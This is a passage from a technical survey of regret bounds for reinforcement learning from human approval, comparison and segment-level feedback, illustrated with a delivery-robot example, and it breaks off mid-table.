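Let $x_k$ be the feature vector behind the $k$-th label. For an approval label it is the list of counts $\phi(\tau)$, and for a comparison it is the difference $\phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2)$. Most of the algorithms in this section repeat four steps:

1. Fit the reward $\hat\theta_k$ to all labels so far by logistic regression with a penalty.
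2. Update the data matrix $V_k = \lambda I + \sum_{j<k} x_j x_j^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The uncertainty of any feature vector $x$ is then $u_k(x) = \sqrt{x^\top V_k^{-1} x}$.
3. Choose a policy, or two policies for a comparison, that could still be the best given this uncertainty.
4. Run it, collect one label and go back to step 1.

The uncertainty of a trajectory shrinks only if the learner has labels on that trajectory or on others that share features with it. With $\lambda = 1$, both of the robot's routes start with an uncertainty of 2. After 100 labels on the lawn route, its uncertainty is 0.10, while that of the pavement route is still 1.94.

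The *confidence region* is the set of all rewards $\theta$ with

$$(\theta - \hat\theta_k)^\top V_k\,(\theta - \hat\theta_k) \le \gamma^2.$$

The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimated reward, narrow in the directions that the labels cover and wide elsewhere. If the true reward lies inside it, the true return of any trajectory is within $\gamma\,u_k(\phi(\tau))$ of the estimated return. The radius $\gamma$ has to be large enough for the set to contain the true reward with high probability.

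An *optimistic* learner gives each policy the highest return that any reward in the region allows. With $\gamma = 1$, the lawn route scores 1 + 0.10 = 1.10 and the pavement route scores 0.25 + 1.94 = 2.19, so the robot tries the pavement. If the pavement had turned out badly, the uncertainty about it would have fallen and the robot would have gone back to the lawn.

The alternative is *Thompson sampling*, also called posterior sampling. The learner draws a reward from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta_k$ and covariance $\gamma^2 V_k^{-1}$, and plans as if it were the true reward. Across draws, a trajectory's return has standard deviation $\gamma\,u_k(\phi(\tau))$, so a trajectory whose return is uncertain will sometimes look best.

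Random draws are much easier to plan with. A planner cannot maximise "estimate plus uncertainty" one step at a time, because the uncertainty of a trajectory is not the sum of the uncertainties of its steps. A random draw is another list of 24 rewards, and standard planning methods quickly find the best policy for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) combines the two ideas for this reason. Its learner receives the sum of the rewards in each episode, so it fits the reward by least squares instead of logistic regression.

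### Where the slope of the sigmoid enters

A label gives information about a probability, and the learner has to convert this into information about a return. Leaving the penalty aside, the best-fitting $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\sum_j \big[\sigma(x_j^\top\hat\theta) - \sigma(x_j^\top\theta^*)\big]\,x_j \;=\; \sum_j \big[y_j - \sigma(x_j^\top\theta^*)\big]\,x_j,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward and $y_j$ is the label. The right-hand side is the accumulated noise in the labels. The left-hand side is the error of the estimate after it has passed through the sigmoid. Each bracket on the left equals the error in the estimated return multiplied by a slope of the sigmoid. Let $\kappa$ be the largest inverse slope over all the scores that can occur. Every slope is then at least $1/\kappa$, so the same noise can hide an error up to $\kappa$ times as large as it could if the slope were 1. This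 gives

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top V_k\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*)} \;\le\; \kappa\,\beta_k,$$

where $\beta_k$ bounds the noise and grows roughly as $\sqrt{d\log k}$. The confidence region therefore needs a radius of about $\kappa\beta_k$.

The inverse slope at a score $z$ is $e^z + 2 + e^{-z}$, so $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the largest score. When customers compare the robot's best trajectory (return 5) with its worst (return −4), the difference is 9 and the inverse slope is about 8,100.

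This argument overestimates the noise, because labels hardly vary when one label is almost certain. If 100 people judge one trajectory, the standard error of its estimated return is 0.2 when the true return is 0 and about 1.2 when it is 5. The inverse slope is 38 times larger at 5, but the error is only about six times larger, the square root of 38. A more careful analysis can therefore replace $\kappa$ with $\sqrt\kappa$, which still grows exponentially.

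### Why regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes

An optimistic learner's loss in any episode is at most twice its uncertainty about the policy it runs. The optimistic score of that policy is at least the optimistic score of the best policy, which is at least $V^*$. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the optimistic score and the true value of the policy it runs, which is at most $2\gamma u_k(x_k)$. For simplicity, this assumes that the policy always produces the same trajectory.

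Total regret is then at most $2\gamma$ times the sum of the uncertainties, and that sum cannot grow quickly. Each new label multiplies the determinant of the data matrix by $1 + u_k(x_k)^2$. If no feature vector is longer than $L$, the determinant after $K$ labels is at most $(\lambda + KL^2/d)^d$. Taking logarithms shows that the squared uncertainties can add up to no more than about

$$\sum_{k=1}^K u_k(x_k)^2 \;\le\; 2d\log\Big(1 + \frac{KL^2}{\lambda d}\Big),$$

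provided $\lambda$ is large enough to keep each uncertainty below 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of $K$ numbers is at most $\sqrt{K}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. Therefore

$$\text{Regret}(K) \;\le\; 2\gamma\sum_{k=1}^K u_k(x_k) \;\le\; 2\gamma\sqrt{2dK\log\Big(1 + \frac{KL^2}{\lambda d}\Big)}.$$

With $\gamma$ of order $\kappa\sqrt d$, regret is of order $\kappa d\sqrt K$, up to logarithms.

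With one unknown, the uncertainty after $k$ labels is about $1/\sqrt k$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt k$ up to $K$ is about $2\sqrt K$. Having $d$ unknowns multiplies this sum by $\sqrt d$ because there are more directions to explore, and by another $\sqrt d$ because the confidence region must be wider.

### Comparisons: two policies that could both be best

With comparison labels, the learner chooses two policies per round, and both count towards regret. If the robot runs its most promising policy twice, the two trajectories are identical and the label is equally likely to favour either one. If it always compares the most promising policy with waiting at the depot, the labels are informative, but waiting loses 5 every time. Averaged over the two policies, the loss is then at least 2.5 per round, so regret grows linearly.

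Pacchiano and colleagues avoid both problems in *Dueling RL*. In every round, their algorithm lists the policies that could still be the best. Writing $\phi(\pi)$ for the expected features of a policy, the list is

$$\Pi_k = \big\{\pi : (\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi'))^\top\hat\theta_k + \gamma\,u_k(\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')) \ge 0 \text{ for every } \pi'\big\}.$$

The algorithm removes a policy from its list as soon as another policy beats it by a margin larger than the uncertainty. From the remaining policies, it picks the two, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, whose difference is the most uncertain.

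This choice bounds the loss in a round by the uncertainty about what the learner measures in that round. With high probability the best policy $\pi^*$ is on the list. Since $\pi_1$ is also on the list, its estimated return is below that of $\pi^*$ by at most $\gamma\,u_k(\phi(\pi^*) - \phi(\pi_1))$. The estimate of that difference may be wrong by the same amount, so $\pi_1$ loses at most twice this. Because $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ were the most uncertain pair on the list, $u_k(\phi(\pi^*) - \phi(\pi_1))$ can't exceed $u_k(\phi(\pi_1) - \phi(\pi_2))$. The same reasoning applies to $\pi_2$. The average loss of the two policies is therefore at most $2\gamma\,u_k(\phi(\pi_1) - \phi(\pi_2))$, and the argument of the last subsection applies.

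Suppose only the pavement route and the lawn route remain on the robot's list. It runs both, and customers prefer the pavement 98 per cent of the time. Once the robot drops the lawn route, it runs the pavement route twice per round. It then learns nothing more from the labels, but it no longer loses anything by running a worse route.

If the learner knows the transition probabilities, Theorem 1 of Pacchiano and colleagues bounds the regret by

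$$(4\kappa\beta_K + 2\alpha)\sqrt{2dK\log\Big(1 + \frac{KB}{\kappa d}\Big)},\qquad \alpha = 20BW\sqrt{d\log\frac{K(1+2K)}{\delta}},$$

with high probability. Here $B$ caps the length of a trajectory's feature vector, $W$ caps the length of the reward vector and $\delta$ sets the allowed chance of failure. The term $\alpha$ is there because the learner chooses policies by their expected features but gets labels on random trajectories. The numbers of states and actions don't appear, and $H$ matters only through $B$.

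If the learner also has to estimate the transitions, it counts how often each action led to each state and adds a bonus for state-action pairs it has rarely tried. Theorem 2 then gives regret of order

$$\kappa d\sqrt K + H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,dK} + H^{3/2}|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,dK},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The paper's abstract has a smaller bound that omits $\kappa$ and some of the factors for states and actions, so the theorem is the safer one to use.

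For the delivery robot, with $d = 24$, $H = 4$, six states and four actions, the two terms for unknown transitions are about $384\sqrt K$ and $470\sqrt K$. With $\kappa = 8{,}100$, the term for the labels is about $194{,}000\sqrt K$. Regret can't exceed $9K$ in this example, so the bound is informative only after about 470 million rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem establishes how regret grows but doesn't give a useful figure for a four-step delivery. Newer algorithms for comparisons remove the exponential factor, as a later section explains.

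Computation is another obstacle. The algorithm has to compare every policy with every other, and even a robot that decides only by state and step has $4^{24}$ policies, about 280 trillion. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) remark that it is unclear how anyone could implement this. They make the same criticism of *Human-in-the-loop* (2022), which extends the method to preferences that need not be linear in known features but still keeps a set of near-optimal policies and runs the most exploratory pair.

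### One approval per episode

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that gets one approval or rejection at the end of each episode. In the paper's example, a robot folds a pile of clothes and the label records whether the clothes ended up folded.

Their learner maximises the expected number of approvals, so the value of a policy is the average of $\sigma(G(\tau))$ rather than of $G(\tau)$. The best policy may then depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to meet the customer on the way to the door, which is worth 3, or to knock over a flowerpot, which is worth −3. At the door it can set the parcel down, which is worth 0.5, or toss it through an open window. The toss is equally likely to land safely, which is worth 4, or to break something, which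 is worth −4.

| Policy | Expected return | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Always sets the parcel down | 0.50 | 52% |
| Tosses it only after knocking over the flowerpot | 0.25 | 67% |
| Always tosses it | 0 | 50% |

Setting the parcel down gives the highest expected return. But after the flowerpot, a careful delivery leaves the return at −2.5, and customers approve only 8 per cent of such episodes. A toss raises the chance of approval to 37 per cent. After a friendly meeting, a toss would cut it from 97 to 63 per cent. Tossing the parcel only after the flowerpot would therefore earn 67 per cent approval on average. A policy that looks only at the state and the step can't do this, because the robot is in the same state at the door in both cases.

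The right objective depends on what the label means. If an approval records success itself, as with the folded clothes, the user cares about the approval rate. If an approval is a noisy sign of how much the customer liked the delivery, maximising approvals makes the robot gamble whenever an episode has gone badly, which the customer would not want. Du and colleagues maximise the return, so they need only policies that depend on the state and step.

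Where the sigmoid is flat, a learner that chooses a return of 5 over one of 6 loses a whole unit of return but hardly any approvals, so the mistake counts for less when the objective is approvals.

The algorithm in Chatterji and colleagues is optimistic. It estimates the approval probability of each trajectory and adds a bonus of $\sqrt\kappa\,\beta\,u_k(\phi(\tau))$, plus bonuses for rarely tried state-action pairs. Their Theorem 3.2 bounds the lost approvals by a quantity of order

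$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+|\mathcal S|)|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|} + H^2 + \sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3 + B^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt K,$$

plus a term that grows only logarithmically with $K$. In this formula, $B$ caps the length of the reward vector, and feature vectors have length at most 1. The inverse slope enters as $\sqrt\kappa$, but the dependence on the number of parameters is steep. With $d = 24$, the factor $\sqrt d\,d^3$ is about 68,000.

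The theorem does not show how to find the optimistic policy. By the last of the robot's four steps there are up to 83,000 possible histories but only six states, and the number of histories grows exponentially with $H$. If the score is a sum over steps, the only part of the history that affects approval is the score so far. A planner can then replace the history with an enlarged state, made up of the current state and a rounded running score.

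The bonus still doesn't split into steps, so Chatterji and colleagues replace it with the sum of the uncertainties of the individual steps, which is larger. This sum may not shrink, because labels on whole episodes can determine a total but leave its parts uncertain, as with the robot's arrival and handover. They therefore assume *explorability*, which means that for every direction in feature space, some policy has expected features that reach at least $\omega$ along it. The assumption fails if a feature counts something that no policy can bring about. When it holds, the learner first finds a mixture of policies that covers all directions, and then runs this mixture in episode $k$ with probability $1/k^{1/3}$.

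These exploratory episodes add up to about $1.5K^{2/3}$, or 15,000 of the first million. They raise the regret to order $K^{2/3}$, with a factor of $1/\omega$ (Theorem 3.6), but they let the learner compute a nearly optimistic policy in polynomial time. One algorithm for approval labels thus had $\sqrt K$ regret and another was efficient, but no algorithm yet had both properties.

### Two earlier approaches to comparisons

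Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) say they gave the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning, in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, DPS, draws two independent samples of the rewards and transitions, plans a policy for each, and obtains a comparison of the two resulting trajectories. While the learner knows little, the two samples differ, and so do the trajectories. As labels accumulate, both samples approach the true rewards and transitions, and the learner usually runs the best policy twice.

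Their proof reaches the square root differently. In each round, the square of the expected loss is at most a constant times the information the round provides about which policy is best. The total information is finite because there are at most $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|H}$ policies that choose an action based on the state and step. For the robot, 48 bits are enough to identify the best one. Summing over the rounds gives regret of order $|\mathcal S|\sqrt{2|\mathcal A|T\log|\mathcal A|}$ after $T$ steps, counting the losses of both policies.

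The guarantee has two weaknesses. It is asymptotic, so it doesn't specify how many steps the learner needs before the bound holds. It also assumes a linear link function, so each extra unit of return changes the probability by the same amount. Because the probability must stay between 0 and 1, a unit of return could shift it by at most 5.6 percentage points for the robot, whose returns can differ by 9. The bound has no factor $\kappa$ because a linear link can't saturate.

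Novoseller and colleagues also used sigmoid labels in their simulations. Over 100 runs in each of three environments, DPS clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and came close to a version of posterior sampling that received numerical rewards. In one environment, RiverSwim, a small reward is easy to find and a larger one is hard to reach. Most versions of DPS did better there with moderately noisy labels than with almost perfect ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that less noisy preferences make it harder to escape the small reward. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, extends posterior sampling with an algorithm that also uses comparisons collected in advance from raters of varying competence. He bounds the shortfall of the final policy rather than the losses during learning.

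Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, object that DPS could need a number of steps exponential in $H$. Their own algorithm, PEPS, doesn't estimate rewards at all. It works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each state, it gives the robot an artificial reward for getting there, and then uses comparisons to find the best action, followed each time by the policy it has already chosen for the later steps. The result is a sample-complexity guarantee, not a regret bound. PEPS finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with about

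$$\frac{H^2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to logarithms. This is within a factor of $H^2$ of the lower bound. Xu and colleagues count comparisons and steps separately, because a person's answer usually costs more than a step. A second version of PEPS needs fewer steps but more comparisons.

PEPS assumes that a policy with a higher expected return also wins more than half of its comparisons, by a margin proportional to the difference in return. Xu and colleagues give an example in which this fails if the labeller always prefers the episode with the higher return. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the expected return but wins only 10 per cent of the comparisons. With noisy Bradley-Terry labels it would win 52 per cent, which satisfies the assumption in this example.

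The assumption can still fail when the labels are noisy. Suppose one policy earns 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and another always earns 0.4. The first has the higher expected return, 0.5, but wins only 46 per cent of the Bradley-Terry comparisons. A learner that searches for the policy with the most wins would therefore choose the second, while one that fits rewards to the same labels could recover the values 5, 0 and 0.4 and correctly choose the first. The assumption holds if the link function is linear, or if the transitions are deterministic and the probability of a correct answer is the same for every pair with different returns.

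### Rewards that are smooth but not linear

All the bounds that depend on $d$ become useless if the reward needs as many parameters as there are states and the number of states is very large. Pavlovic and colleagues instead assume that the reward and the transition probabilities are smooth functions of the state and action. They measure smoothness with a *kernel*, a function that specifies how similar two state-action pairs are. A label on one trajectory then also gives information about similar ones. The number of features can be infinite, so the bound cannot depend on $d$.

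A number $p > 1$ takes its place and describes how quickly the importance of the features falls off. The $j$-th most important feature has a weight of at most a constant times $j^{-p}$. For the widely used Matérn kernels, $p = 1 + 2\nu/D$, where $\nu$ measures smoothness and $D$ is the number of dimensions of the state-action space. Pavlovic and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the kernel, that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and don't depend on the step, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

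The PROSTO algorithm fits the reward by kernel logistic regression. It then makes two copies of the estimate, adds an independent random function to each, plans a policy for each, runs both policies and asks for one comparison. Randomness again makes planning feasible, because a bonus based on the uncertainty of a whole trajectory would require knowing the trajectory in advance.

The difficulty in the proof is that the learner estimates the value of the next state from data that also shaped its value estimates. The confidence bounds must therefore hold for every value function that the algorithm might produce. In a linear model this class is small. In a kernel model its size can grow so quickly with $K$ that the bound becomes worthless. Pavlovic and colleagues strengthen the penalty in the regression as $K$ grows, which keeps the estimates smooth and the class manageable. Theorem 4.1 then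 gives regret of order

$$\kappa H^3\,K^{\,1 - \frac{(p-1)^2}{2p(p+1)}},$$

up to logarithms and with the powers of $H$ simplified to the larger one. The exponent is always below 1, so the average loss goes to zero, but it can do so extremely slowly:

| $\nu/D$ | $p$ | Regret grows as | Rounds needed to halve the average loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | $K^{0.62}$ | 6 times as many |
| 1.25 | 3.5 | $K^{0.80}$ | 33 times as many |
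| 0.5 | 2 | $K^{0.92}$ | 4,096 times as many |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | $K^{0.97}$ | about a billion times as many |

With $\sqrt K$ regret, the last column would be 4. The guarantee is therefore useful in practice only for very smooth rewards in few dimensions. It also still includes the factor $\kappa$, which, for rewards between 0 and 1, is about 57 for four-step episodes and about 485 million for 20-step episodes.

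PROSTO runs in time polynomial in $K$, and Pavlovic and colleagues describe it as the first efficient algorithm for this setting whose average regret goes to zero. Even for learners that see a numerical reward after every action, they know of only one earlier result, from 2024, that covers all Matérn kernels, and they know of no efficient way to run its algorithm. They don't know whether PROSTO's rate is the best possible. The only known methods with optimal rates divide the state-action space into small regions and learn separately in each, but a label on a whole episode depends on all the regions the trajectory passes through.

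## How does the length of the judged segment change the regret?

The algorithms in the previous section collect one label for each whole episode. As a result, their regret bounds increase with the inverse slope of the sigmoid, which grows exponentially with the largest return a label can cover. Shorter segments have smaller returns, where the sigmoid is steeper, but they require more answers from the person. Du and colleagues analysed how this trade-off affects the regret.

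If each episode is split into $m$ segments of $H/m$ steps, $K$ episodes yield $mK$ labels. The person judges whole episodes when $m = 1$ and single steps when $m = H$.

When customers give the delivery robot one label per episode, they approve the pavement route 99.3 per cent of the time and the lawn route 73.1 per cent. With two labels, the routes differ only in the first half of the episode, where customers approve the pavement 50 per cent of the time and the lawn 1.8 per cent. The second halves both have a return of 5, so they are approved equally often. With four labels, customers approve each move across the lawn 11.9 per cent of the time, so the labels also show which steps were bad.

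### SegBiTS

SegBiTS is the algorithm that Du and colleagues propose for approval labels when the learner knows the transition probabilities. It takes as inputs the allowed chance of failure $\delta$, the penalty $\lambda$ and

$$\alpha = e^{Hr_{\max}/m} + 2 + e^{-Hr_{\max}/m},$$

which is the inverse slope of the sigmoid at the largest return a segment can have. In episode $k$ it does the following:

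1. It fits the reward $\hat\theta_{k-1}$ to all $m(k-1)$ labels so far by logistic regression with a penalty.
2. It updates the data matrix $V_k$ from the previous section. Every segment adds its own term, and $\alpha\lambda$ replaces $\lambda$.
3. It draws a random vector $\xi_k$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance $\alpha\,\nu(k-1)^2\,V_k^{-1}$. The number $\nu$ grows only polynomially with the segment length, $r_{\max}$ and the number of parameters.
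4. It adds the noise to the estimate, which gives the sampled reward $\tilde\theta_k = \hat\theta_{k-1} + \xi_k$.
5. It finds the best policy for $\tilde\theta_k$ with a standard planning method.
6. It runs this policy for the whole episode and collects the $m$ labels.

This is Thompson sampling, with noise scaled so that the sampled return of the best policy exceeds its true return with probability at least $1/(2\sqrt{2\pi e})$, about 12 per cent. The learner therefore overestimates the best policy's return often enough to keep trying that policy.

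SegBiTS is efficient and its regret grows as $\sqrt K$. Neither algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues has both properties. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because SegBiTS maximises return, while their algorithms maximise approvals.

### The exponential factor

Theorem 4.1 of Du and colleagues bounds the regret of SegBiTS, with high probability and up to logarithms, by

$$e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}\;\nu(K)\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{Kmd\,\max\Big\{\frac{H^2}{m\alpha\lambda},1\Big\}} + H\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha\lambda}}\right),$$

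where $d$ is the number of state-action pairs. The first factor comes from $\sqrt\alpha$, which equals $e^{Hr_{\max}/2m} + e^{-Hr_{\max}/2m}$.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so $Hr_{\max} = 50$. With one label per episode, the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. With 20 labels it is $e^{1.25} \approx 3.5$, and with 100 labels it is $e^{0.25} \approx 1.3$. Du and colleagues say that the regret decreases at an exponential rate as the number of segments $m$ grows. More precisely, $m$ divides the exponent, so doubling the number of segments replaces the factor by its square root. Going from one segment to two reduces the factor from 72 billion to about 270,000, while going from 50 to 100 reduces it from 1.6 to 1.3.

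The remaining factors are also large. Du and colleagues' bound scales as $d^3$, where $d$ is the number of state-action pairs, and they say they did not try to make the polynomial factors tight. With 45 pairs, $d^3$ is about 91,000. No learner can lose more than 100 per episode in this example, so even with a label on every step, the bound is uninformative for roughly the first million episodes.

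When the learner doesn't know the transitions, a variant called SegBiTS-Tran adds a bonus for rarely tried state-action pairs, as the algorithms in the previous section do. Its regret bound still has the factor $e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}$, plus a polynomial term for learning the transitions.

### Why no learner can avoid it

Du and colleagues construct a family of problems in which every learner's regret has nearly the same exponential factor, so the factor is not a weakness of SegBiTS or of its analysis.

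The agent starts in one of $n$ states, each equally likely. From each of them, one action leads to a good state, where the agent stays and earns $r_{\max}$ at every step. All other actions lead to a slightly worse state, where it earns $(1-\varepsilon)r_{\max}$ at every step. The agent earns the same reward on the first step as on the later ones. Every segment therefore returns either $x = Hr_{\max}/m$ or $(1-\varepsilon)x$, and if $x$ is large, both returns lie where the sigmoid is flat.

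With $Hr_{\max} = 50$, $m = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two returns are 50 and 45. People reject the better episode about once in $5\times10^{21}$ judgements and the worse one about once in $3\times10^{19}$. After a billion approvals, a learner still cannot tell which action is better, and each wrong choice adds 5 to the regret.

The proof measures the evidence in the labels by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses. For small $\varepsilon$, one episode provides evidence of at most about

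$$m\,(\varepsilon x)^2\,\sigma'(x),$$

since each of the $m$ labels has to reveal a difference in return of $\varepsilon x$ through a sigmoid with slope $\sigma'(x)$. There are $n|\mathcal A|$ combinations of starting state and action, so each gets about $K/(n|\mathcal A|)$ episodes. While the total evidence on a combination is below about 1, the learner can't reliably tell whether its action is the good one. The hardest gap for $K$ episodes is therefore about

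$$\varepsilon \approx \frac1x\sqrt{\frac{n|\mathcal A|}{Km\,\sigma'(x)}}.$$

A constant fraction of the episodes then goes to wrong actions, at a cost of $\varepsilon Hr_{\max} = \varepsilon mx$ each. The regret is of order

$$K\varepsilon mx \approx \sqrt{\frac{n|\mathcal A|\,mK}{\sigma'(x)}} \approx e^{x/2}\sqrt{n|\mathcal A|\,mK}.$$

The exponent in the theorem is slightly smaller, $(\tfrac12 - c_0)\,Hr_{\max}/m$, where $c_0$ can be any constant between 0 and ½. The $c_0$ accounts for the slope being a little steeper at the worse return, $(1-\varepsilon)x$, than at $x$.

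This argument works only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and for that $K$ must be large. Theorem 4.2 requires

$$K \ge e^{Hr_{\max}/m}\,\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|m}{H^2r_{\max}^2c_0^2}.$$

In the running example, with 45 state-action pairs and $c_0 = 0.1$, the lower bound applies only after about 1,800 episodes for $m = 20$. For whole-episode labels ($m = 1$), it applies only after about $4\times10^{22}$ episodes, which is too many to run in practice.

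Before that point, regret cannot reach 72 billion times $\sqrt K$, because that would exceed the maximum of 100 per episode. But the learner may not improve at all during that time. In the problem with returns of 50 and 45 and five actions, a learner that guesses loses 4 per episode on average, and its labels give it no basis for choosing better for something like $10^{19}$ episodes. In practice, the exponential factor describes how long regret can grow linearly.

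The hard problems also give the agent nearly the maximum reward at every step. In problems where good and bad steps offset each other, a long segment can have a return near zero, and its label is then as informative as a short segment's.

### Sum feedback

With sum feedback, the number of segments hardly affects the regret. Du and colleagues assume that the reward at each step has independent noise with a standard deviation of about 1, and that the learner sees the noisy total for each segment.

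In an episode of 100 steps, a learner with $m = 1$ gets one number, whose noise has a standard deviation of 10. With $m = 100$ it gets 100 numbers, each with a noise standard deviation of 1, but the noise in their total still has a standard deviation of 10. Shorter segments reveal which steps earned the reward, but regret depends on the return of whole policies, and the learner gets no more information about that total.

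The same cancellation appears in the data matrix. More segments add more terms, but each feature vector has a smaller norm, so the uncertainty about a policy's return stays about the same.

Efroni and colleagues had already proved $\sqrt K$ regret for one sum per episode. Du and colleagues improve their bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$ with an algorithm called E-LinUCB. It begins with a planned exploration phase that uses an E-optimal design, the mixture of policies that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix, so that no direction in reward space stays poorly covered. The uncertainty of any policy is then at most 1, whereas the earlier analysis bounded it by $H/\sqrt\lambda$. After this phase, the algorithm is an ordinary optimistic learner.

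The algorithm's regret is of order $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\sqrt{HK}$, up to logarithms, plus a term that doesn't grow with $K$ but includes $H^5$. The lower bound is $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|HK}$. Apart from a logarithm in the upper bound, neither leading term depends on $m$, so even a numerical reward after every step would not remove the factor $\sqrt{HK}$.

This result depends on where the noise comes from. If a person scores clips from 1 to 10 and is off by about one point whatever the clip's length, the sum of 100 scores has an error with a standard deviation of about 10, while a single score for the whole episode is off by about 1. Cutting the episode into more segments would then make the estimate of the total worse. Approval labels have the same problem, as shown below.

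### The experiments

Du and colleagues tested approval labels in a simulated task with nine states, five actions, $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.5$. After the first step, the agent is in either a good state, which earns 0.5, or a bad one, which earns −0.5. One action leads to a good state 90 per cent of the time, and the other four do so 10 per cent of the time. The algorithms ran for 30,000 episodes with between 1 and 100 segments, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

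Regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose, with both known and unknown transitions. It grew "explosively", in the paper's word, when the number of segments dropped from 20 to one. The paper's discussion gives the exponents as 2.5 for 20 segments and 50 for one, but this leaves out $r_{\max}$. Under the theorem, they are 1.25 and 25.

The experiment confirms the direction of the effect but can't confirm its size. The best policy earns 39.6 per episode on average and the worst loses as much, so total regret over 30,000 episodes can't exceed 2.4 million. The theorem's factor is 20 billion times larger for one segment than for 20. For regret to differ by that ratio, a learner with 20 segments would need a total regret of at most about 0.0001.

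Part of the increase also comes from the algorithm's random noise. With $m = 1$, the term $\alpha\lambda I$ in the data matrix is about $5\times10^{21}\lambda$, whereas 30,000 episodes add at most $3\times10^8$ in any direction. Unless $\lambda$ is very small, the noise hardly shrinks during the run, even if the labels are informative. The labels in this task are also saturated when $m = 1$, and the plots combine the two effects.

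For sum feedback, Du and colleagues used a smaller task with three states, five actions and 1,000 episodes, because E-LinUCB must search all policies. Regret stayed almost constant for small $m$ and fell slightly for large $m$, which fits the logarithm in the bound. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm's formula gives an exploration phase of at least 69,000 episodes for this task. If the experiment had followed it, all 1,000 episodes would have been exploration, and that alone would have made regret flat in $m$.

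### Large state spaces

Bounds that grow with the number of states are not useful for a robot that sees through a camera, because it can encounter too many different images. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the results to linear Markov decision processes, where $d$ known features describe each state-action pair and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in these features. The bounds depend on $d$ rather than on the number of states, which can be infinite.

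Their version of SegBiTS works in the same way and keeps the factor $e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}$. Their lower bound for approval labels is stronger than the earlier one. For any learner, some problem leads to expected regret of order

$$e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}\,d\sqrt{Km}.$$

The exponent no longer has the slack $c_0$, and the bound grows with $d$ instead of the square root of the number of state-action pairs, as it did in Du and colleagues' bound. To get this factor, Liu and colleagues make each action a list of $d-1$ switches, each set to $+1$ or $-1$. Each step earns close to $r_{\max}$, minus $2\Delta$ for every switch in the wrong position. The learner has to find each switch's correct position from labels that are nearly always approvals, and $\Delta$ is just small enough that $Km$ labels are too few to determine any of them.

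The theorem requires $r_{\max} \ge \tfrac12$ and, like the earlier one, a number of episodes that grows as $e^{Hr_{\max}/m}$. For sum feedback, Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order $d\sqrt{HK}$, which match up to logarithmic factors and again don't depend on $m$.

Unknown transitions are harder to handle here than in a small tabular problem, because the learner is uncertain about the rewards of whole segments but about the transitions of single steps, and a bonus for a whole segment again doesn't split into bonuses for its steps.

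The solution is to handle uncertainty about the reward and the transitions separately. In each episode, the algorithm draws many reward samples and computes a plan for each, with a bonus only for uncertain transitions. It then follows the plan with the highest predicted return. Each sample has at least a 12 per cent chance of being optimistic about the best policy. For 20,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.1$, the algorithm draws 116 samples per episode, so at least one is almost certainly optimistic. The regret bound has the same exponential factor plus a polynomial term of order $d^2H^2\sqrt K\,(\nu(K)/\sqrt\lambda + r_{\max})$ for the transitions.

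### How short should a segment be?

Both papers conclude that more segments speed up learning from approval labels. Their lower bounds don't support this all the way down to single steps. The bound of Liu and colleagues depends on $m$ through $\sqrt m\,e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}$, and the derivative of its logarithm is zero where

$$\frac{1}{2m} - \frac{Hr_{\max}}{2m^2} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = Hr_{\max}.$$

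At this point the largest possible return of a segment is 1. With more segments than that, the exponential factor is close to 1, so the factor $\sqrt m$ makes the lower bound rise again. Neither paper mentions this.

The noise in a one-bit label doesn't shrink with the segment. When a segment's return is near zero, its approval label has a variance of about one quarter, whether the segment covers one step or 50. Cutting each segment in half doubles the number of labels but also halves the difference that each label has to reveal. The evidence is proportional to the number of labels times the square of the difference, so it drops by half. For long segments, the steeper slope of the logistic curve at smaller returns more than makes up for this loss. For short segments, the slope is already close to its maximum of one quarter, so cutting them further can't increase it much.

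A simple calculation shows the effect without any theorem. Suppose one policy earns 0.5 at each of 100 steps and another earns 0.45. The last two columns of the table give the number of episodes and labels per policy needed for the difference in approval rates to reach twice its standard error.

| Segments $m$ | Best return of a segment | $e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}$ | $\sqrt m\,e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}$ | Episodes per policy | Labels per policy |
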